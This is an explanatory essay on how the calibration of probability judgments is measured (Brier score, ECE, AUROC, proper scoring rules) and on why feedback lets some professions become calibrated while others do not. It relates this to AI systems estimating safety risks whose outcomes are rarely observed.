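# Which alignment-relevant judgments by AI systems lack the feedback that calibration needs

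## What calibration is and how it is measured

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a judge states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain, and the forecaster's other percentages are just as accurate. Language models will give a probability for almost anything, and people have begun to ask them about safety. Suppose a developer asks a model how likely the code it has just written is to pass a test, and how likely the model's release is to lead to a serious accident. The developer can check the first answer in seconds by running the test, but may never be able to check the second. If the developer decides against releasing the model because the second probability is high, nobody will find out whether the release would have led to an accident.

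Four kinds of judgment matter for AI safety and for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend: what a model can do (could it break into a bank's network?), how it will behave (would it hide a mistake from its operator?), what harm its release will cause, and what will follow years later. Finding out whether a forecast was right can take decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts about nuclear proliferation and national borders that people had made in 1988 and 1997. The last of the 25-year forecasts could not be scored until 2022, and some of the forecasts about nuclear war run to 2097.

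Risk modellers are among those who put such questions to AI systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) aims to estimate how much AI help would improve attackers' chances, which takes thousands of separate numbers. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists the team approached agreed to take part, so the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, produce estimates in the role of five invented experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates that using human experts instead takes up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model. Such estimates could inform a decision to release an AI model, hold it back or add safeguards. AI models sometimes also act on their own estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of coding contracts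 that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. They asked the models to estimate their probability of success on each contract and to accept or decline it.

### Calibration and discrimination

The statistician A. P. Dawid defined calibration using rain forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). We group the days with similar forecasts, find the proportion of days in each group on which it rained, and plot that proportion against the forecast. The forecaster is well calibrated if the points lie on the diagonal. Dawid also saw that this is a low standard, since a forecaster could meet it by giving the long-run frequency of rain every day.

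*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) compares two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts a 100 percent chance of rain on the rainy days and 0 percent on the dry ones, while the other forecasts 50 percent every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The 50 percent forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 means sorting no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a model's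 accident probabilities could all be ten times too high and its AUROC could still be perfect.

Level is the business of two other measures. Overconfidence about success, as Barkan and colleagues compute it, is the average success rate a model predicts minus the rate it achieves. A model that expects to solve 80 percent of its tasks and solves 60 percent is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at each level of confidence separately. In the version that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used, one sorts the forecasts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

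ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) · |pₖ − fₖ|

Here n is the number of forecasts, nₖ the number in bin k, pₖ their average stated probability and fₖ the fraction that came true.

### The Brier score, worked through

Calibration and discrimination meet in a single number, the Brier score, after the US Weather Bureau meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

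Brier score = (1 / n) · Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) uses a formula that adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

Suppose a model makes 100 forecasts about whether pieces of code will pass their tests. It gives 50 of them a 0.8 probability of passing, and 30 pass. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.2, and 10 pass. In the 0.8 group, each pass adds a squared error of 0.04 and each failure adds 0.64, for a total of 14. In the 0.2 group, each pass adds 0.64 and each failure adds 0.04, for a total of 8. The Brier score is the average squared error over all 100 forecasts, or 22/100 = 0.22.

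That score is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the frequency in its group:

Σ (nₖ / n) · (pₖ − fₖ)² = 0.5 · (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.5 · (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.02

The refinement part is the average variance of the outcomes within each group:

Σ (nₖ / n) · fₖ(1 − fₖ) = 0.5 · (0.6 · 0.4) + 0.5 · (0.2 · 0.8) = 0.20

A judge gets a low refinement part by sorting cases into groups with similar outcomes, which Foster and Hart treat as the mark of expertise. The calibration part depends only on the groups' labels, which are easy to correct once the outcomes are known. Here, changing every 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the calibration part to zero without changing the sorting. A judge with no ability to sort could also get a calibration part of zero by stating 0.4 every time, since 40 of the 100 pieces of code pass.

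| What the judge states | Brier score | Calibration part | Refinement part | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 or 0.2, same groups | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 every time | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |

The judge who always states the base rate has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and has the worst Brier score in the table. The miscalibrated model would be more useful for deciding which pieces of code to inspect.

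Miscalibration still harms whoever takes the stated probabilities at face value. Suppose a developer skips human review whenever the stated chance of passing is above 0.7. With the original labels, 50 pieces of code go out without review, and 20 of them are faulty. With the corrected labels, every piece gets a review. Foster and Hart (2026) prove a general version of this in *Proper Calibeating*. If one scores forecasts by the payoffs of the decision at hand, the calibration part of the score equals the regret from acting on the forecasts as stated.

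### Scores that reward honesty

Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. Under some scoring systems of the time, a forecaster got a better score by reporting something other than what he thought would happen. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution from which the outcome is drawn, and strictly proper if no other forecast has as good an expected score.

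The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes one line. If the event has probability q and the judge states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The judge controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Without the squaring, a judge can lower its expected loss by reporting more certainty than it has. For example, a judge who believes 0.7 and is scored by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome expects a loss of 0.42 from saying 0.7 but only 0.30 from saying 1.

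Proper rules can differ sharply over rare disasters. Suppose one release in a hundred leads to a serious accident. A judge who always states 1 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always states zero gets 0.0100. The scores are almost the same, though most people deciding on a release would care a good deal whether the risk was one in a hundred or zero. The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, gives an infinite penalty for stating zero if the event then happens. The choice of rule matters less for calibration than for expertise, which the refinement part of the score measures. Foster and Hart show that a forecasting method whose Brier calibration part shrinks to zero in the long run is also calibrated under every other bounded proper rule, whereas the choice of rule can change which of two forecasters has the better refinement part.

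Researchers use ECE widely, although it is not a proper score. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities are scattered between one third and two thirds. A judge who ignores the evidence and always says 0.5 gets an ECE close to zero. A judge who states each true probability exactly gets an ECE of at least one third, because no two forecasts are the same, so each is in a group of its own, where the observed frequency is either 0 or 1. Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. A developer who rewarded a model only for low ECE would therefore be rewarding it for reporting the base rate.

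ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If instead 30 of the 50 forecasts at 0.8 came true and 20 of the 50 at 0.2, the ECE would be 0.20 with two bins but zero with one, because the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 0.5 and the errors cancel. Overconfidence about success would also be zero, for the same reason. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, point out that for a model that uses a continuous range of probabilities, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE from data alone, however large the sample. They propose sorting the forecasts by size, multiplying each forecast's error by its neighbour's and averaging the products, which needs no bins. The impossibility result seems to be more of a worry in theory than in practice, since it relies on a calibration gap that varies wildly between neighbouring probabilities.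 Small samples and bins chosen for convenience are more likely to make an ECE misleading.

### Three separate questions

Whether a judge is calibrated, how it could become calibrated, and how anyone could show that it is are separate questions, and missing outcomes affect each differently. If nobody ever learns whether releases cause accidents, nobody can show in the usual way that a judge is calibrated about them, and it is harder for the judge to become calibrated. But its probabilities may still match the true frequencies.

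Calibration is a property of a set of judgments, and the choice of set can decide whether a judge counts as calibrated. If a set contains 990 perfectly calibrated forecasts about code and ten forecasts about accidents that are each 0.5 too high, the ECE for the whole set is at most 0.005. Dawid similarly warns that when forecasters correct their labels, a good overall record does not guarantee a good one on every subset. Good calibration on coding tests therefore does not by itself show whether the accident forecasts are calibrated.

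Foster and Hart give a very simple way to improve a forecaster's calibration. Each time the forecaster is about to say 80 percent, their method substitutes the frequency with which the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecast was 80 percent. In the long run, this removes the calibration part of the Brier score without losing the forecaster's expertise, whatever the outcomes are. But it requires the outcome of every earlier forecast. Training a language model with rewards for calibration also requires outcomes, and people need prompt, clear outcomes to become calibrated. For kinds of questions that supply no outcomes, a judge would have to learn calibration on other questions and transfer it.

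It takes more than a few outcomes to show whether a judge is calibrated. If the claims a judge rates at 0.8 are true 80% of the time, a result as poor as 30 out of 50 turns up about once in a thousand tries. A result as poor as three out of five turns up about a quarter of the time, so it is very weak evidence against the judge, even though the success rate is the same. The judge's own confidence that it is calibrated is not evidence, because Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability and learns each outcome before the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far.

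People tend to use the opinions of other people or other models in place of outcomes. One human expert checked Claude's cyber-risk estimates for implausible values. Such a check can catch a large error, but it can hardly show whether an estimate should be 20 or 30 percent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes it as promising that simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with those of human experts or with known baselines. But correlation, like AUROC, doesn't measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall, so estimates that were all exactly twice the correct values would still correlate perfectly with them.

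Agreement among models is even weaker evidence of calibration. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected answers from 241 models on the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. The mean was 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Newer models agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points compared with 5.5 for older ones. Models trained on much the same text would probably converge like this whether the true figure were 1 percent or 50.

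## Why some professions become calibrated and others do not

The best evidence on how much seeing outcomes improves judgment comes from people whose jobs require predictions. Most people are overconfident when they put numbers on their judgments. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that when people are 90 percent confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70 percent of the time. Members of a few professions do much better, while members of others do no better than students, even after decades of work.

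### Five professions

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities of rain in its public forecasts since the 1960s. Forecasters set these probabilities by judgment, with statistical output as one of their aids. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) compared nearly 25,000 rain forecasts, made by forecasters in Chicago over four years, with the weather that followed. The stated probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies along the whole scale. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that Murphy and Brown found in 1985 that forecasters were more accurate than the available statistical techniques for some kinds of weather.

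Top bridge players do about as well. In bridge, partners bid for a contract, which commits them to winning a certain number of tricks. In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), Keren asked players after the bidding how likely the contract was to succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident. Both groups find out within minutes whether they were right, so prompt feedback alone can't explain the experts' calibration. The experts had also played far more, knew more about the game, and had more reason to care about the odds.

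Doctors are the usual contrast. In 1981, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied physicians at an outpatient clinic who were treating patients for possible pneumonia. The physicians greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia, but they responded sensibly to differences in how well each symptom predicted the disease and seemed to use its base rate correctly. Their estimates therefore still contained information about which patients were more likely to have it.

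Accounts of a study of doctors' pneumonia diagnoses differ on how overconfident the doctors were. The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate* quotes the popular book *Risk Intelligence*, which reports that only about 15 percent of the patients whom doctors judged 90 percent likely to have pneumonia had it. Overcoming Bias' *Overconfidence Erases Doc Advantage* gives 88 percent for the doctors' estimate and 20 percent for the share who had it. Both versions seem to describe the top end of the same calibration curve. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, who reviewed the study in 1982, put the highest level of confidence at about 88 percent and the share of those patients with pneumonia at under 20 percent. The popular figure is therefore a fair rounding of a real result, but it covers only the most confident judgments, so we can infer little from it about the doctors' accuracy over all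 their patients.

Some evidence favours the doctors. Christensen-Szalanski's *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* found that experienced clinicians accurately judged the frequency of the diagnoses behind a cough. Most physicians also acted consistently on their estimates, treating patients above some threshold probability as having pneumonia, although the threshold varied a great deal between physicians. A doctor who worries about missing a case of pneumonia may also say "90 percent" to mean "I would treat this", in which case the policy would be sensible even though the stated probability is wrong. But the overestimates aren't limited to one clinic or one disease. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), a survey using four written cases, found that resident physicians, attending physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants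 all overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after seeing test results.

In a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp, people who read more of a case study became much more confident in their judgments but barely more accurate. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Oskamp recruited eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates to read about a real man in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 questions about his personality and behaviour, choosing from five possible answers to each. Between the first instalment and the last, their average confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent, while their accuracy rose only from 26 to 28 percent. Guessing would have scored 20 percent. The professionals were no more accurate than the students.

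Lawyers eventually see how their cases end, but outcomes alone do not seem to be enough to make them calibrated. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty et al., 2010) asked 481 US lawyers to state a minimum goal for a case heading to trial and the probability of achieving it, then compared their estimates with the results. The lawyers were overconfident, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. Asking some of them to list reasons why they might fail did not help. A lawyer may wait a year or more for each result, and by then the goal has often changed in negotiation and the lawyer has forgotten the original estimate. Lawyers also have an incentive to sound confident to clients and to believe in their own cases.

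### What the better environments have in common

The most influential explanation comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition failed, and Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree, but found that they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment. The environment has to be predictable enough for there to be something to learn, and the person needs an adequate opportunity to learn it.

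Klein's fire commanders met both conditions. They usually considered a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they saw a problem. They could do this because they had learned over more than a decade how flames spread and how buildings look before they collapse. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could also spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. Some of the signs they used had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

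As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview, and felt he could see how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he remained just as confident about the next candidate. He did get feedback, but only as a statistic about the whole programme, and the vivid impression each person made on him influenced him more.

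James Shanteau had reached a similar position in *Competence in Experts* (1992) by sorting professions. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, accountants and weather forecasters generally performed well. Clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts generally did not, and doctors were somewhere in between. The good performers tended to judge physical things that stay much the same from case to case. Their problems were repetitive, and they could get feedback and break a problem into parts. The poor performers mostly judged what people would do. These features occur together, as nearly all of them do in weather forecasting, so comparing professions cannot show which of them account for good performance.

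Robin Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments by the quality of their feedback. In a kind environment, people find out promptly and accurately whether they were right, while in a wicked one the feedback is missing or misleading, and experience can make their judgment worse. Hogarth's best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who was unusually successful at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues to make his diagnosis and didn't wash his hands in between, so he made his predictions come true by spreading the disease.

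Milder versions of this are common. Wright and colleagues repeat an example from Hillel Einhorn in which a busy waiter guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them poor service. They tip badly, and the waiter concludes he is a good judge of customers, but he never finds out what they would have tipped after good service. Rain forecasters don't have this problem because their forecasts don't affect whether it rains.

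Feedback can also be accurate but too sparse to learn from. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth mission, NASA's official estimate of the risk was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. As *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* points out, that is like launching every day for three centuries and expecting a single accident. The 24 earlier safe launches were only weak evidence for this estimate, because even if the true risk had been one in a hundred, a thousand times higher, there would still have been a 79 percent chance of 24 safe launches in a row. This may be part of why expertise helps so little in judging hazards. Wright and colleagues evaluated nine studies that compared experts' and lay people's judgments of risk, and found little evidence that the experts were more accurate.

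The judge also has to pay attention to the feedback. Wagenaar and Keren asked blackjack dealers, who see thousands of hands a week, how often certain kinds of hand occur. The dealers were no better calibrated than people who had never worked in a casino. Dealers follow the same rules whatever the odds, so they have no reason to track them. Weather forecasters do have a reason to pay attention, because users depend on their numbers and complain about them.

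Kahneman and Klein's two conditions explain skill better than they explain calibration. An unpredictable environment limits discrimination, but judges can still avoid overconfidence by falling back on the base rate. To become calibrated, judges need a record of what they said and what happened. Doctors often lack a record of what they said. In the pneumonia research, physicians tended to order X-rays for the patients they suspected most, so they must have seen plenty of clear X-rays from patients they had thought were ill. But in ordinary practice, doctors write down a diagnosis and rarely a probability, so a clear X-ray looks like one more patient who turned out to be fine instead of evidence against a stated 90 percent.

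The record also has to be up to date. Dawid's proof that forecasters must expect to be calibrated assumes that each outcome arrives before the next forecast. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without such feedback, a judge should expect to be calibrated only if the events are independent of one another. Suppose an analyst gives each of ten candidates from the same party a 70 percent chance of winning, and all ten races depend on one national swing. The party will probably win nearly all of them or nearly none, so the observed frequency will be far from 70 percent even if the analyst's view was reasonable. If the results come in one at a time, the analyst can see the swing after two or three and adjust the remaining forecasts, but otherwise a mistaken assumption about the swing affects all ten.

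### Experiments that vary the feedback

Comparisons between professions leave too many things free to vary at once. Experiments can hold the task fixed and change what people learn about it. The literature separates three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Example | Usual effect on calibration | Usual effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | This patient did not have pneumonia | Mixed | Little or none |
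| Performance | When you say 90 percent, you are right 70 percent of the time | Better | Little or none |
| Environmental | A high fever is associated with pneumonia | None, or more overconfidence | Better |

Performance feedback has the best record. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and state how confident they were, in 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After each session, an experimenter spent five to ten minutes going over each participant's calibration graph and scores with them. Calibration clearly improved, and most of the improvement seems to have come from the first session.

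Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether this kind of training also improves discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. All participants worked on art history. Some received feedback on their performance, and others were taught about the art. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination, while teaching improved discrimination and increased overconfidence. As with Oskamp's readers, learning more about the subject raised confidence faster than accuracy, although these participants did become more accurate. A profession that trains its members thoroughly in the subject but never shows them their own record is therefore likely to produce knowledgeable, overconfident people.

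Outcome feedback alone is a less reliable way to improve calibration. In 1992 Benson and Önkal had people forecast the winners of 55 college football games a week for four weeks. One group received a list of its previous forecasts alongside the actual scores. Its overall overconfidence fell, but its calibration and Brier scores got worse. Overconfidence can fall while calibration worsens because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overconfidence figure. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, point out that the experiment had no group without feedback, so four weeks of practice might have produced the same changes. Among the groups that received performance feedback, people told about their calibration became better calibrated, while those told about their discrimination did not improve on any measure.

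Niu and Harvey ran two experiments comparing people who received feedback on their forecasts with people who did not. They showed participants real inflation figures from 20 unnamed countries and asked them to make a forecast and say how confident they were in it. Some participants then learned the actual figure. People usually expect inflation to be higher than it turns out to be, and feedback reduced both this bias and their overconfidence. The gains persisted after the feedback stopped, so people had learned from it and weren't just trying harder because someone was checking. More frequent feedback did not produce larger gains.

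However, the forecasts were no more accurate overall, because feedback after every judgment added enough random error to cancel the benefit of the smaller bias. This is likely because a single outcome is mostly noise. Someone who learns that their last forecast was two points too high may cut the next one by two points, even if most of the miss was bad luck. Performance feedback avoids this by averaging out the luck across forecasts.

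Outcome feedback also seems to help mainly when the questions are similar. Winman and Juslin asked people which of two causes of death was more common among Swedes. Overconfidence disappeared by the fourth of six blocks of questions among those who received feedback and remained among those who didn't. Keren and Subbotin each found that feedback had no effect on confidence in answers to unrelated general-knowledge questions. Zakay did find an effect with such questions, but only when people answered on a computer, and the experiment had just ten participants in each group. People can use an error on one question to judge a related one, but they learn very little about the boiling point of mercury from getting the date of a battle wrong.

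How well people learn from outcomes also depends on the number of clues they must weigh. Psychologists have often had people predict an outcome, such as an exam grade, from several clues, such as past marks and absences. With more than two or three clues, people usually learn nothing from outcomes alone, and in complex tasks outcomes can make their performance worse. Todd and Hammond's explanation was that an outcome shows that a prediction was too high, but not which clue the person weighted wrongly.

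These experiments show fairly consistently that calibration is quick to learn and that discrimination takes far longer. A person who is always 20 points too confident needs only one correction. Larrick and Feiler estimate that the highest levels of expertise take about ten years or 10,000 hours of experience, although some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000. One session with a calibration graph can improve calibration a great deal, so some professions probably remain overconfident more because nobody shows them the graph than because they have difficulty learning from it.

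But quick learning may also be narrow. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that their training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, and they could not say why it sometimes failed to generalize. About a third of their participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before any training. Larrick and Feiler report more generally that experts' superior performance transfers little to other fields, so good calibration about rain is weak evidence of good calibration about anything else.

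### The geopolitical tournament

Laboratory training lasts hours or weeks, but a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran for years. It asked about important matters, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by only 3 percentage points. As events unfolded and forecasters updated their answers, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate.

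Moore and colleagues assigned some forecasters to training and some to teams. The training taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for both overconfidence and excess caution. About an hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. The teams, which shared forecasts and comments online without meeting, were more accurate and slightly better calibrated than individuals. Forecasters with both training and a team were overconfident by only 1 point. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that training of under an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in each of four years.

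This is much better than the political experts did in Philip Tetlock's earlier long-term survey, published in 2005. They were persistently overconfident and no more accurate than people forecasting outside their own field. Moore and colleagues note that those experts lacked incentives for accuracy, training in probability, practice, and timely, unambiguous feedback. The tournament was designed to provide all of these. Since the experiment varied only training and teamwork, it can't show how much of the improvement came from feedback. The participants were also volunteers who forecast in their spare time, and the organisers chose questions that would have clear answers before the project ended. The tournament is good evidence that people can be calibrated about politics under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about which of those conditions are necessary.

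### Difficulty and base rates

Part of the gap in calibration between professions comes from how hard their questions are, rather than from what their members have learned. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard–easy effect. According to Stone and Opel, people are best calibrated on questions they get right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

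People's calibration can improve because they get better at a task, even if they learn nothing about confidence. In 1977 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff trained people to tell European handwriting from American. The trained group got 71 percent right and the untrained group 51 percent, and the trained group was also better calibrated. If everyone in both groups had said "75 percent" every time, the untrained group would have been overconfident by 24 points and the trained group by only 4. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff attributed the improvement in calibration to the task being easier after training.

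Oskamp's psychologists faced very hard questions, which would explain some of their overconfidence. But difficulty doesn't explain why their confidence kept rising while their accuracy stayed flat. Some of the early laboratory work has a related weakness, because the experimenters chose too many trick questions that most people get wrong. When later researchers drew questions at random, overconfidence shrank a great deal. Researchers still find overconfidence in other tasks where this criticism is harder to make, though the effects seem to be smaller.

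Calibration also depends on base rates. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days in one city, and 5 percent of coughing patients at a clinic have pneumonia. To justify a forecast of 90 percent, the weather forecaster needs evidence that is 21 times as likely on a wet day as on a dry one. The doctor needs evidence that is 171 times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If the doctor's evidence is only as strong as the forecaster's, the correct estimate is about 53 percent. A forecaster and a doctor who are equally good at reading evidence, and equally careless about base rates, will therefore have very different calibration graphs. The physicians in the 1981 study appeared to use base rates correctly, so carelessness about base rates can't fully explain their results.

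Random error also contributes to miscalibration. If a doctor's estimates vary by chance around the right value, the patients with the highest estimates will include many whose estimates were too high by chance. Fewer of these patients will then have the disease than the doctor estimated, even if the doctor has no bias. Wright and colleagues conclude that random error can explain much, but not all, of the miscalibration that researchers have observed. It should affect the top of the scale most when the disease is rare, and the famous pneumonia figure comes from that part of the scale.

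### Intelligence analysts

Intelligence analysts, whom Shanteau had listed among the poor performers, are the most awkward case for the feedback account. Mandel and Barnes, in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found very good calibration and discrimination. When the analysts erred, they were mostly underconfident, saying 70 or 80 percent when they could have said 90. They were more underconfident on harder forecasts, which is the reverse of the hard–easy effect. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

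These analysts judge what people and governments will do, which few would call a regular environment, and intelligence agencies are not known for scoring forecasts. The analysts still had some feedback, in the form of outcomes, on the forecasts where they looked good. Mandel and Barnes could score a forecast only if they could find out what had happened, and an analyst who follows the same part of the world for years would usually have found out too. It is much less clear that the analysts had regular performance feedback, the kind that works best in experiments, and the study did not compare analysts who received feedback with analysts who didn't.

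Accountability may partly explain the analysts' calibration. They write for sceptical superiors and for officials who will remember a confident mistake, which would explain why they erred towards caution, especially on the forecasts that mattered most for policy. Tetlock's political experts had less to lose from a bold prediction. If this explanation is right, pressure from readers can partly replace a scored record of forecasts, provided the readers eventually learn who was wrong.

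## The argument from missing outcomes

Even prompt and unambiguous feedback can mislead, as it did for the physician who spread the typhoid he predicted. An outcome teaches calibration well if it meets six conditions:

1. People agree in advance what will count as the event. Suppose a man warns a friend that her new job "won't work out". If she is well paid but bored two years later, both of them can think they were right.
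2. The outcome arrives soon. A 30-year-old who puts the chance of outliving her savings at 10 percent may wait 60 years to find out.
3. Similar cases come up many times. Most people buy only a few houses, and a leaking roof in one of them hardly shows whether the buyer is too optimistic about houses in general.
4. The outcome comes to light whatever people decide. Someone who walks past a restaurant because it looks bad never finds out what the food was like.
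5. The judgment does not change the outcome. A manager who gives the best mentors to the trainees she expects to do well will probably find that they do well.
6. Someone other than the judge measures the outcome. A teacher who predicts which pupils will write good essays, and then marks the essays himself, can easily be right every time.

Rain forecasts meet all six conditions. Most other judgments fall short on some of them, but good calibration may still be possible when only a few are unmet. The Canadian intelligence analysts were well calibrated even though their outcomes were slow and varied.

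Even people who try to be precise often fail the first condition. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old forecasts by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. The prediction did not specify how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Precise wording is not always enough. A 1967 prediction gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in the year 2000, but the two available sources for the actual number disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15.

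Late or rare outcomes mostly leave a judge with too little to learn from. Outcomes that the decision hides, or that the judge changes or measures, can be more harmful, because the judge may build up a long record that makes it look more accurate than it is. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) explains this by comparing the cases a person learns from with the cases where the person applies the lesson. More experience helps if the two differ only by chance, but it may not help if they differ systematically.

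### When the decision hides the outcome

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 software updates before customers receive them. She blocks 100 because she thinks each has a 30 percent chance of causing an outage, and passes the other 900 because she thinks each has a 2 percent chance. Eighteen of the 900 cause outages, which is exactly 2 percent. Nobody installs the blocked updates, so her apparently perfect record contains no information about whether 30 percent was right.

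| True risk of the blocked updates | Outages prevented | Harmless updates blocked | ECE, all 1,000 updates | AUROC, all 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 98 | 0.028 | 0.50 |
| 3% | 3 | 97 | 0.027 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 0.030 | 0.86 |

Every row would produce the same record of 900 passed updates and 18 outages. In the top row, the reviewer can't tell good updates from bad ones, and in the bottom row she can do so very well but greatly underestimates the risk of the worst ones. Suppose an outage is as bad as delaying ten harmless updates. Blocking an update is then worthwhile when its risk is above one in eleven. Her blocks do more harm than good if the true risk of the blocked updates is 3 percent, but prevent far more harm than they cause if it is 60 percent. If she had passed everything, there would have been between 18 and 118 outages, and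 the data alone can't narrow that range.

She could find out by releasing 20 of the blocked updates, chosen at random. She should expect about one outage if the true risk is 3 percent, six if it is 30 and twelve if it is 60. A trial of this size would distinguish 3 percent from 60 but would be little help in distinguishing 25 from 35. It would also cause real outages if she was right to worry. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, point out that a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly faces the same choice. To test his guesses, he would have to give good service to some customers he expects to tip badly and poor service to some he expects to tip well, and he would lose money if his guesses were good. They doubt that people who understand this would choose to test their guesses. Hardly anyone would think the experiment worth running if the blocked item might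 kill people.

### Why confidence survives

Einhorn and Hogarth explained in 1978 how people stay confident in poor judgment while receiving plenty of feedback. They drew on research on clinical and other judgment in which, they wrote, predictive ability had low and sometimes zero validity. In their formal model, a judge accepts some cases and rejects others, and sees outcomes only for the accepted ones. The share of good outcomes among these depends on the judge's ability, but also on how many cases would have turned out well anyway, how many the judge accepts, and whether acceptance itself improves the result. Over a wide range of conditions, a judge with poor ability could learn to be overconfident and stay that way.

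A hiring manager can have a good record without being able to pick good applicants. Suppose 70 of 100 applicants would do well in a job, and a manager hires 20 of them after interviews that predict performance no better than chance. About 14 of the 20 will do well. If good mentoring helps half of the others succeed, the manager sees about 17 successes out of 20 and concludes that the interviews work. About 56 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have done well, but the manager never finds this out.

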